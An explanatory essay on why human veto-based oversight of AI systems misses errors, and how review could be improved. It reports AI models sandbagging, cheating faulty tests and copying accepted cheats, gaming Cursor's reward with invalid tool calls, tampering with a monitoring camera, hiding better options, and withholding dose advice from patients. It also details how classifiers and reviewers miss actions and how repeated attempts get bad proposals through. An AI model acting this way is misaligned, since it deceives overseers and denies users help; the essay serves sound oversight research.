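An AI system can also leave good options out of what it shows. Suppose an agent searches 40 flights for a business trip and shows the traveler one. The traveler would rate the best of the 40 at 90 out of 100, the one shown at 55, and rejecting it and starting again at 50. A traveler who doesn't know about the better flight will sensibly accept. The veto guarantees only an outcome as good as starting again, so the traveler can lose 35 points without the agent proposing a bad flight. Showing three flights instead of one doesn't help if the agent leaves out the best ones. This can happen without any bad motive, for example if the agent uses a website that lists the flights with the highest commission first.

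The closest evidence comes from medical questions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether AI models tell patients less than they tell doctors about the same problem. In one example, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, can't get a new prescription, and knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded answers to the patient, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one every time a psychiatrist asked about such a patient.

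All five models with usable results withheld more from patients than from doctors. The average gap was small, at 0.22 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, and the scenarios were designed to provoke caution. The two versions of each question also differed in more than who was asking. In the sedative example, Claude openly refused, so the patient at least knew that something was missing, whereas a list of three flights doesn't show that others were left out.

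Gringras also found that people who look for omissions can disagree about what counts as one. A detailed evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 answers, but a second AI judge scored 477 of them (87%) zero for omission. Under the judge's scoring rules, a refusal counted as nearly harmless if it referred the patient to usable help. Two doctors who applied the same rules to a sample agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. A more careful reviewer with those instructions would therefore probably have missed the same omissions.

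### Work that is worse than it could be

A model might also do less than it can, which AI researchers call sandbagging. If an agent finds three security flaws and reports two, its report contains no false statement to reject. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a model to report only the flaws that a weaker overseer would find.

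*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could recognize models that deliberately underperform. One team trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless given a password, and trained three others to have odd but harmless habits as a distraction. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models' answers and internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

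Five models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a catch rate. The team that trained the models also trained them to escape detection, which may make them harder to catch than a model that developed the same behavior by accident. In 2025 Anthropic judged that people would notice the deliberate underperformance it was then seeing in experiments, but today's models are much more capable. The auditing game is still discouraging for ordinary review, because the investigators were experts who knew that some models might be underperforming deliberately and had weeks of working time to find them.

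In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had become worse before Anthropic traced the unintended decline to three product changes, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation, and that neither its staff's own use nor its tests initially reproduced the problem. Anthropic's tests had also missed a decline in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by Willison (2025).

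Users succeeded by combining what they knew. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), they swapped examples and test results online to work out what had changed. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes one user who analyzed months of logs from a consistent working environment. Even that user dated the decline to February, although the first change Anthropic identified came on March 4. The user may have found another problem or misjudged when the decline began.

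These users could compare Claude's work with its work a few weeks earlier. If a model had held back from its first day, they would have had no better period for comparison and would probably have concluded that the task was too hard for it.

### A gap of three percentage points

Suppose an AI system recommends which applicants should receive a loan, and a loan officer can reject any recommendation. Two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but the system recommends loans for 70% of one and 67% of the other. The difference comes from borderline applicants, and refusing any one of them is defensible. The officer could examine every file with perfect care and find no recommendation to reject.

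To detect the gap, somebody has to compare approval rates. Statisticians usually want a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. The number of cases needed from each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.70 − 0.67)² ≈ 3,800.

The first factor reflects the required power and false-alarm rate, and the second reflects how much approval decisions vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take far more cases to detect. The last column assumes an officer who sees 50 applicants a day, half from each group:

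| Approval rates | Cases needed per group | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 350 | 14 |
| 70% and 67% | 3,800 | 150 |
| 70% and 69% | 33,000 | 1,300 |

By the time the officer had enough cases to detect the three-point gap, about 114 people would have lost a loan because of it. If the disadvantaged group made up a tenth of applicants, the officer would need about 21,000 cases in total instead of about 7,500.

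People also find it hard to make such comparisons from separate cases, an effect Cordova (1992) studied in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes several experiments in which students saw the sex, performance and pay of staff at an imaginary company that discriminated in all ten departments. Students who saw one large table were much more likely to notice the discrimination than those who saw the departments one after another. A reviewer who approves one proposal at a time gets even less help with the comparison than the second group did. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* adds that people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less, but had more difficulty when the unfairness was less blatant. The loan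 example is of this harder kind, since none of its cases is blatant.

A reviewer's judgment of bias can also depend on which decisions they see. *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) found that people judged the same decisions differently depending on whether they saw who had been accepted or who had been rejected. They expected equal numbers in the group they saw and overlooked what they could have inferred about the other. If 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and the system accepts half of each, a reviewer who sees only the 40 men and 10 women accepted may suspect bias against women, while one who sees only the rejections may suspect bias against men.

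Telling reviewers to watch for discrimination may mainly change how readily they object. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people screened pay decisions one by one for gender bias. They were more likely to flag decisions that denied someone a raise and decisions that fitted their expectations about who suffers discrimination. This mostly reflected a lower threshold for flagging rather than a better ability to tell fair decisions from unfair ones. Each unfair decision also broke a known rule about who deserved a raise, so the task was easier than finding a gap across decisions that are each defensible on their own.

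Even a table of many decisions can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a bank's first branch approves 80% of 400 applicants from group A and 85% of 100 from group B. Its second branch, which handles riskier loans, approves 50% of 100 from group A and 55% of 400 from group B. Group B does better at both branches, but overall the bank approves 74% of group A and only 61% of group B. To judge whether the system is fair, the reviewer has to compare applicants with similar qualifications who applied for similar loans.

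### Steps that are acceptable one at a time

Harm can also build up when a reviewer compares each request only with the situation just before it. Suppose a company uses an agent to write its weekly sales report:

| Week | What the agent requests | Why a careful reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To read the customer database | The report needs sales figures |
| 3 | To send email to colleagues | The sales team wants the report by email |
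| 6 | To send email outside the company | A marketing agency needs a summary |
| 9 | To run at night without prompts | Staff want the report by morning, and every run so far has gone well |

After week 9, the agent can send the whole customer database to anyone while the staff are asleep. A misunderstood instruction, or one planted by an attacker in a customer record, would be enough to cause this. The reviewer could have seen the danger in week 9 by remembering the three earlier approvals and considering them together. That gets harder as permissions pile up, because 20 permissions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

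Small risks add up even when the steps don't interact. If a reviewer approves 50 steps that each have an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 39%.

When several agents share a task, there may be no reviewer who sees every step. Suppose one agent asks to delete a company's old backups, and its reviewer approves because a new backup service holds a copy. A second agent asks to erase and rebuild the new service's storage, and its reviewer approves because the old backups still exist. A third agent asks to upgrade the database, and its reviewer approves because the company has two sets of backups. Each reviewer checked the facts and was right at the time. But if all three actions go ahead that evening and the upgrade fails, the company loses its data.

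In a milder, real case, Claude Code got worse after a series of changes that reviewers had accepted separately. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays. Then it began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions so they would resume faster, but a bug kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. Finally, it told the model to write shorter answers, which combined with other changes to its instructions to make its code worse. The buggy change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

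Because each change affected different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. But the case is only partly an example of cumulative harm, because the second change contained an ordinary defect that a reviewer could have found, and most of the damage came from separate problems that overlapped rather than from their combined effect.

### What experienced reviewers need in order to notice

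Experienced reviewers notice some patterns over time. A senior programmer may realize that an agent never writes tests for failed payments, and staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County often used other information about a family to recognize that its risk score was too low. Experience helps most when the pattern is large and frequent and the reviewer knows what to expect without the machine.

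It helps much less with small differences. Suppose the loan officer remembers the last 100 decisions perfectly, 50 from each group. With true approval rates of 70% and 67%, the disadvantaged group will do as well as the other group or better in about four out of ten such samples. The mammogram readers also had experience with their software, yet several didn't notice that it had started to miss far more cancers. To find such patterns reliably, reviewers need more than memory:

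| Error | Records | Comparison | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Cases in which the AI reported nothing | Findings by someone who hasn't seen the AI's output | 600 such cases for a 95% chance of including at least one omission that affects 1 in 200 |
| Hidden options | Every option the AI found, and why it dropped the others | A separate search by a person | A random selection of the AI's lists |
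| Underperformance | Results, model version and settings for each task | The same kinds of task in earlier periods and with other models | 1,100 tasks per period to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75% |
| Bias | Approvals and refusals, with each person's group and qualifications | Equally qualified people from different groups | 3,800 cases per group for a gap of 70% to 67% |
| Cumulative harm | All current permissions and recent actions, across every agent | The present situation with the one at the start | The complete list, since a sample could leave out the dangerous combination |

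The sample sizes for underperformance and bias again assume 80% power. A reviewer who tests many groups or weeks will also get a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons where nothing is wrong.

Some of these records are hard to keep. A bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to, and Anthropic found in 2025 that its own privacy rules made users' complaints harder to investigate. An AI system's account of the options it considered may also be incomplete, so the reviewer needs to search for options separately.

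A loan officer who finds the three-point gap can't correct it by rejecting recommendations one at a time, because each is defensible. Correcting it requires changing how the system ranks borderline applicants, and a veto over individual loans doesn't let the officer do that.

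## What happens when an AI system learns which proposals get approved

A loan officer's vetoes could change how an AI system ranks applicants if its developer used them as training data. But training would discourage only the mistakes the officer noticed, and it would reward the ones the officer approved. The same problem arises wherever an AI system's later proposals depend on which earlier ones people accepted.

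### How approval reaches the system

Training is the most common way for an AI system to learn which proposals get approved. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

Some products train directly on users' decisions. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

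0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed at least a fifth fewer, which is a real improvement. But the reward depends only on whether the programmer pressed the key. A wrong suggestion that looks right earns 0.75 points if the programmer accepts it, and a right one that looks wrong loses 0.25 if they don't.

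Approval can also influence an agent that isn't being trained. When a user rejects a command, the agent can revise it and ask again. Agents on a team can often read what their teammates submitted and whether it was accepted.

Whoever assigns the work may favor agents with a good approval record. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models that learned to cheat automated tests. They then had other models assign tasks to coders, based partly on which coders had passed tests before. Several of the assigning models chose a cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder.

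### Why the remaining errors are harder to see

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors a month, and half of them are visible to the reviewer. The reviewer catches 80% of the visible errors and, by luck or vague suspicion, 5% of the others. The developer then trains the system on the reviewer's decisions, which removes 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the others.

| | Before training | After training |
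|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 50 | 5 |
| Other errors | 50 | 45 |
| Errors caught | 42.5 | 6.25 |
| Errors that go through | 57.5 | 43.75 |
| Catch rate | 42.5% | 12.5% |

The system has improved: it makes half as many errors, and 24% fewer go through. But the catch rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, as can happen in code review when tests remove the easiest defects first. Almost 98% of the errors that go through are now of the less visible kind, up from 83%. A manager who counted only the errors caught would see an 85% drop and could easily overestimate how much safer the system has become.

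None of this requires intent to deceive. Training treats an error that nobody vetoed like good work, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones that pass review. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist antibiotics. The result can resemble the seventh kind of misbehavior, proposals shaped to pass review.

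The example assumes that the system does the same amount of work, training introduces no new errors, and the reviewer stays equally alert. The last assumption is optimistic, because when errors are rare, people look less closely and get less practice at recognizing them. Training could also replace visible errors with less visible ones. If this happened to 15 of the 45 visible errors that disappeared, 58 errors would get past the reviewer, slightly more than before training.

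The example is too pessimistic if training fixes the cause of the errors. A coding model that learns to check whether a function expects dollars or cents will make fewer such mistakes, including those a reviewer would have missed. If training removed 90% of both kinds of error, only 5.75 errors would get through, and the catch rate would stay at 42.5%.

An AI system can learn to exploit gaps in what its developer measures. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that Cursor retrains on users' reactions and updates as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. The agent learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits,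 because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

Any one of those questions might have been reasonable, so a user had little to object to. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the agent's overall behavior, and changed the reward. The company argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they need the work to succeed. That is a good argument about errors that get in the user's way, but the agent usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a flaw that causes trouble a month later still counts as a success.

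### Whether human ratings make errors more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who check them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened this evidence by examining the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In one task, the model answered questions about a story, but the program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

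Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. They reran only one of the original three setups and didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers. They accept that the general risk is real, and note that it has already appeared in production systems trained on users' feedback.

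Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that many companies also shorten the text they train on and that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. The second point also applies to much veto-only oversight. The two sets of results are compatible if training on approval mostly improves accuracy when raters can check the answer and mostly improves persuasiveness when they can't.

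Approval may also reward misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the evaluator's top rating rose sharply to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test set, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured also became much more common, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Ten attempts at the same approval

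A high catch rate protects less than it seems to if an agent can keep trying. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad proposals and judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of ten bad attempts passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

A log of ten attempts might then show nine correct vetoes and one miss, a catch rate of 90%, even though the harmful action went ahead.

Independence is a strong assumption. In each row of this table, the reviewer catches 90% of bad proposals at the first attempt, but the chance that a bad version passes within ten attempts varies widely:

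| What happens after a rejection | Chance that a bad version passes |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats the error, and the reviewer judges each attempt afresh | 65% |
| The agent repeats the error; the reviewer always catches four-fifths of errors, and catches the rest half the time | 20% |
| The agent fixes the error half the time, and the reviewer approves the fixed version | 18% |
| The agent repeats the error, and the reviewer always judges the same error the same way | 10% |

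A reviewer who remembers the earlier attempts will usually do better than the first row. They may do worse if they tire, or if each revision removes the feature they objected to but leaves the underlying problem. If the catch rate started at 90% and fell by five percentage points with each attempt, a bad version would have a 68% chance of passing within five attempts.

Limiting the number of attempts helps. Claude Code's auto mode involves the user after three refusals in a row. If each check catches 90% of bad actions and the judgments are independent, an AI that keeps proposing bad actions has a 27% chance of getting one through before then.

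Hu and colleagues found that agents may also behave worse when they revise. After seeing a cheating teammate's code, GPT-5.5 cheated on fewer than 1% of its first attempts. When its first attempt failed and it could revise its code after feedback, it cheated in about 4% to 30% of cases, depending on the teammate. These problems were harder, since the agent had already failed them once, so the feedback may explain only part of the increase. The feedback also came from an automated test, so the experiment doesn't show how agents respond to a person's veto.

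### When agents see what others got accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how approval affects other agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were told not to bypass the tests or tailor code to them, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke either prohibition to make the faulty test pass.

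When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. When agents saw a record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated too.

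The 34% figure is hard to interpret because the baseline is unclear. In one experiment, 33% of team agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, apparently because they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that statement, only 6% of agents with an empty record cheated. Seeing a rejected cheat may therefore have had a large effect or almost none. The audit experiment is better evidence because the two records differed by only one line.

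An accepted cheat shows other agents a method that works and gives them a reason to think cheating is allowed. A veto removes that reason, but the method stays in the record. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop them from spreading.

The effect could carry over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

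In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agents in the same networks cheated on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents helped much more when the cheat was unlabeled than when the record showed it as accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated in the first case and 82% in the second.

These percentages don't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The agents had no honest way to pass the problems, an automatic check rather than a person accepted the cheats, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About four-fifths of the agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than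 GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models seems to depend on the version and the task.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent sees k accepted pieces of earlier work. Let a be the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and s the chance that an agent who sees no cheats passes the check. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of accepted work by about

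k × a / s.

If agents see five pieces of work, with a at 10% and s at 80%, the factor is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out. On harder problems, where s is only 30%, the factor rises to about 1.7 and the cheat spreads. Honest successes dilute the cheats, so cheating spreads most easily where honest work often fails.

This also shows how a mediocre reviewer could be useful. In the harder case, a reviewer who caught just over 40% of cheats would bring the factor below one, provided they approved all the good work and other agents never saw the rejected work. If rejected cheats stay in the shared record, as in Vaid's experiments, the veto is much less effective.

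AI reviewers, like people, may be more likely to approve bad work when it appears to succeed. When Hu and colleagues used separate models to check code before delivery, the checkers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the checkers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

### Judging each step in advance

Some researchers want AI systems to pursue the right kind of approval. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it predicts an overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length.

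A goal-directed agent, by contrast, chooses whatever best achieves its goal. If the developer specifies the wrong goal, a capable agent may hide the problem, because an overseer who discovered it would interfere. An approval-directed agent's failures should be milder. If its overseer rates actions carelessly, for example, the agent should do careless work but have no separate goal to protect.

An approval-directed agent should follow the judgment a user would reach after an hour's thought, rather than learn what users click. A user may take two seconds to approve a command that they would reject after thinking longer. The overseer could still make mistakes after an hour's thought, and an agent that searches hard for the highest rating may find an action that the overseer rates highly only because they misunderstand it. The overseer's understanding also limits what the agent can achieve. In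 chess, the agent would play the moves the overseer considers good, even if it had found better ones.

Farquhar and colleagues developed a related idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it:

credit for a step = reward now + expected later rewards.

An early step that makes a later check easier to pass therefore earns extra credit, even if nobody would have approved of it for that reason. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgment that the overseer makes before seeing the outcome:

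credit for a step = reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one test of MONA, a language model decided whether to approve invented loan applications. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

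After ordinary training, the model's decisions depended on the applicant's nationality, which the researchers confirmed by changing only the nationality in the applications. The monitor hardly ever objected. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality and were roughly as accurate as they could be without using it. MONA made reliance on nationality less common but didn't make the monitor any better at catching it.

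The loan test is weaker evidence that monitoring teaches a model to hide things. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training.

MONA also helped in two other experiments. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training raised the model's score on its own tests, but the model trained with MONA did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. In the second, an agent in a simple simulated world could tamper with the camera that monitored its work, and it did so more often when training rewarded it for looking further ahead.

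These demonstrations were small. The language-model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far less capable than current models. For the programming test, the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve.

The method also has limits that better models won't remove:

- It doesn't help when a single step is bad but looks good, such as an answer that flatters the user. The overseer has to catch that error directly.
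- The overseer's judgment must not depend on the outcome. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided from the rewritten loan application, decisions depended on nationality again.
- Each step must be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. A single large step can contain a whole harmful plan.
- The agent may miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

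Because of this loss of performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct. They proposed it mainly for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

MONA also can't make up for an overseer's lack of foresight. In the earlier example of the sales-report agent, a careful reviewer approved four permissions one at a time, and together they let the agent send out the customer database. If that reviewer provided the advance judgments, MONA would still reward the agent for requesting each permission, and would remove only the extra reward for requesting them in order to combine them later.

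## Changes that make human review catch more

Companies can improve human review by changing which proposals reach the reviewer, when the reviewer forms a judgment, how they measure missed errors, and how much damage a missed error can do. Large trials support some of these changes, while support for others comes mainly from small experiments and reasoning.

### Fewer and better-chosen questions

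People who face many prompts stop reading them, so one remedy is to let software clear the routine actions. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates:

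| | Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real overreaching actions missed, of 52 | Invented data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. A developer could instead send everything the first stage flags to a person. That person would see about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, and would have to reject 89% of the flagged overreaching actions to match the second stage. Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of the commands they were shown, which were openly dangerous.

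The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions. But if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, a classifier without this material can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

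In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request, but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The user could often say in seconds whether they consent, so it may be better to use the classifier to detect danger and ask the user only about consent.

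The test contains only 52 overreaching actions because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in real work and a person to notice and label it. Invented cases are much easier to produce, but the people who invent them choose what counts as dangerous, so the classifier's lower miss rate on the invented thefts may partly reflect how recognizable they were.

Neither test would reveal a blind spot shared by the classifier and the agent, which are both Claude models. Suppose each recognizes 90% of dangerous actions, and the agent avoids proposing the ones it recognizes. The classifier then has to judge the remaining 10%, which the agent considered safe. It would catch 90% of these if the two models' mistakes were independent, but none if their mistakes were identical, however well it did on dangerous actions in general.

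The classifier caught 83% of real cases, so it is far from sharing all of the agent's mistakes, and its different instructions and information should help keep it that way. A classifier from another developer might share fewer. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when an agent works on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Letting AI sort the cases

Software can also direct people's attention without clearing anything itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this approach with about 106,000 Swedish women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system rated the risk of each examination and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations, and two read the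 high-risk ones.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed in the following two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that this cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to an interim analysis.

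Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women in their group were diagnosed in the next two years, a difference that could be due to chance. If all 76 cancers would otherwise have been found within two years, later diagnoses should have fallen much further. Some were probably slower-growing cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, and some might never have caused harm. The result is still encouraging because the AI group had fewer large and aggressive cancers among the later diagnoses.

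Unlike in veto-only oversight, at least one radiologist read every examination, and no result went out just because nobody objected. The trial is therefore good evidence for using AI to decide where people should look hardest, but it doesn't show what would happen if the AI cleared women by itself and a radiologist could only object. The trial was also limited to moderately to highly experienced radiologists using one AI system with one type of mammography machine.

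### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to look for reasons to agree with it. A company can prevent this by having them record their own answer beforehand. Suppose a reviewer working alone and an AI checker would each catch 70% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 91%. If the reviewer follows the checker, the figure stays at 70%.

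This idea has also been tested in breast screening practice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Any case whose AI risk score passed a set threshold went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had selected it. This method did better than conventional reading. It kept the human and machine judgments separate until there was a disagreement to settle, unlike the Swedish trial, where radiologists could see the AI's marks as they read.

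In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green is otherwise skeptical of human oversight but also accepts that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they work with algorithms. But committing to an answer can make people ignore good advice as well as bad. The dermatologists who judged skin lesions before seeing the AI's answer usually kept their own judgment, whether or not it was right. A meeting like the one in ScreenTrustCAD reduces this problem, because the person who made the first judgment no longer decides alone whether to change it.

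The main drawback is that a reviewer who first works out the whole answer spends the time the AI was supposed to save. With coding agents, a quicker method is to write down the limits of a task before the agent starts. A user who writes "delete only branches on my own machine" can check the agent's command against that limit without having to work out the command themselves. This protects against an agent that does too much, but not against a wrong answer within the limits.

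A company could also require reviewers to give a reason whether they approve or reject, so that approving is no longer the easier choice. Some organizations instead require a written justification or a supervisor's consent only for overriding the machine. Green lists such rules among the practices researchers still need to evaluate.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons can fail too. For example, prescribers have chosen a promise to monitor the patient from a menu and then not done it. A specific question may be harder to answer without thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments.

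Such questions have to be rare. In the earlier example with 10,000 proposals, review was worth only about six seconds per proposal, so a reason that takes 20 seconds to write would use more time than review is worth. Asking for a reason makes more sense for the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage.

### Planted errors

Reviewers who almost never see a bad proposal get little practice at recognizing one, and their employer can't tell how many they miss. Planting harmless errors among the real proposals addresses both problems. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and then telling the screener whether they caught it. The widespread use of this method shows that it is practical on a large scale, but doesn't prove that screeners find more real weapons. Becker and colleagues reported that adding test items to a laboratory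 search made people less likely to miss rare targets.

Signal detection theory suggests how much planting might help. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are bad, and the reviewer tells good from bad as well as in the earlier example and treats a miss as ten times as costly as a false veto. The company then plants 90 errors that the reviewer can't distinguish from real ones, so about 1% of what the reviewer sees is bad:

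| | Nothing planted | 90 errors planted |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught, of 10 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Good proposals rejected | 5 | 159 |

The catch rate more than quadruples, but each additional catch comes with about 45 false vetoes. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false veto, planting errors makes matters worse, because it misleads a sensible reviewer into being too suspicious. It helps when misses are much worse than that, or when reviewers demand too much evidence because they bear the delay themselves but not the harm. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer reads every proposal. If many reviewers approve without reading, planted errors could give them a reason to read, which could raise the catch rate with fewer false vetoes per additional catch.

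Planted errors also measure attention. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a company needs about 80 planted errors in each period. That is feasible for a team but slow for one reviewer who sees two a week. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors by their style.

The planted action must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it, as it was in Anthropic's tester study. If a bug is planted in real code, someone has to remove it afterwards. A company that trains its AI system on reviewers' decisions has to exclude the planted errors, or the system could learn from the ones reviewers approved.

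Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss a planted error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who fear punishment may reject anything unusual, which would raise their scores without improving their judgment.

### Making missed errors recoverable

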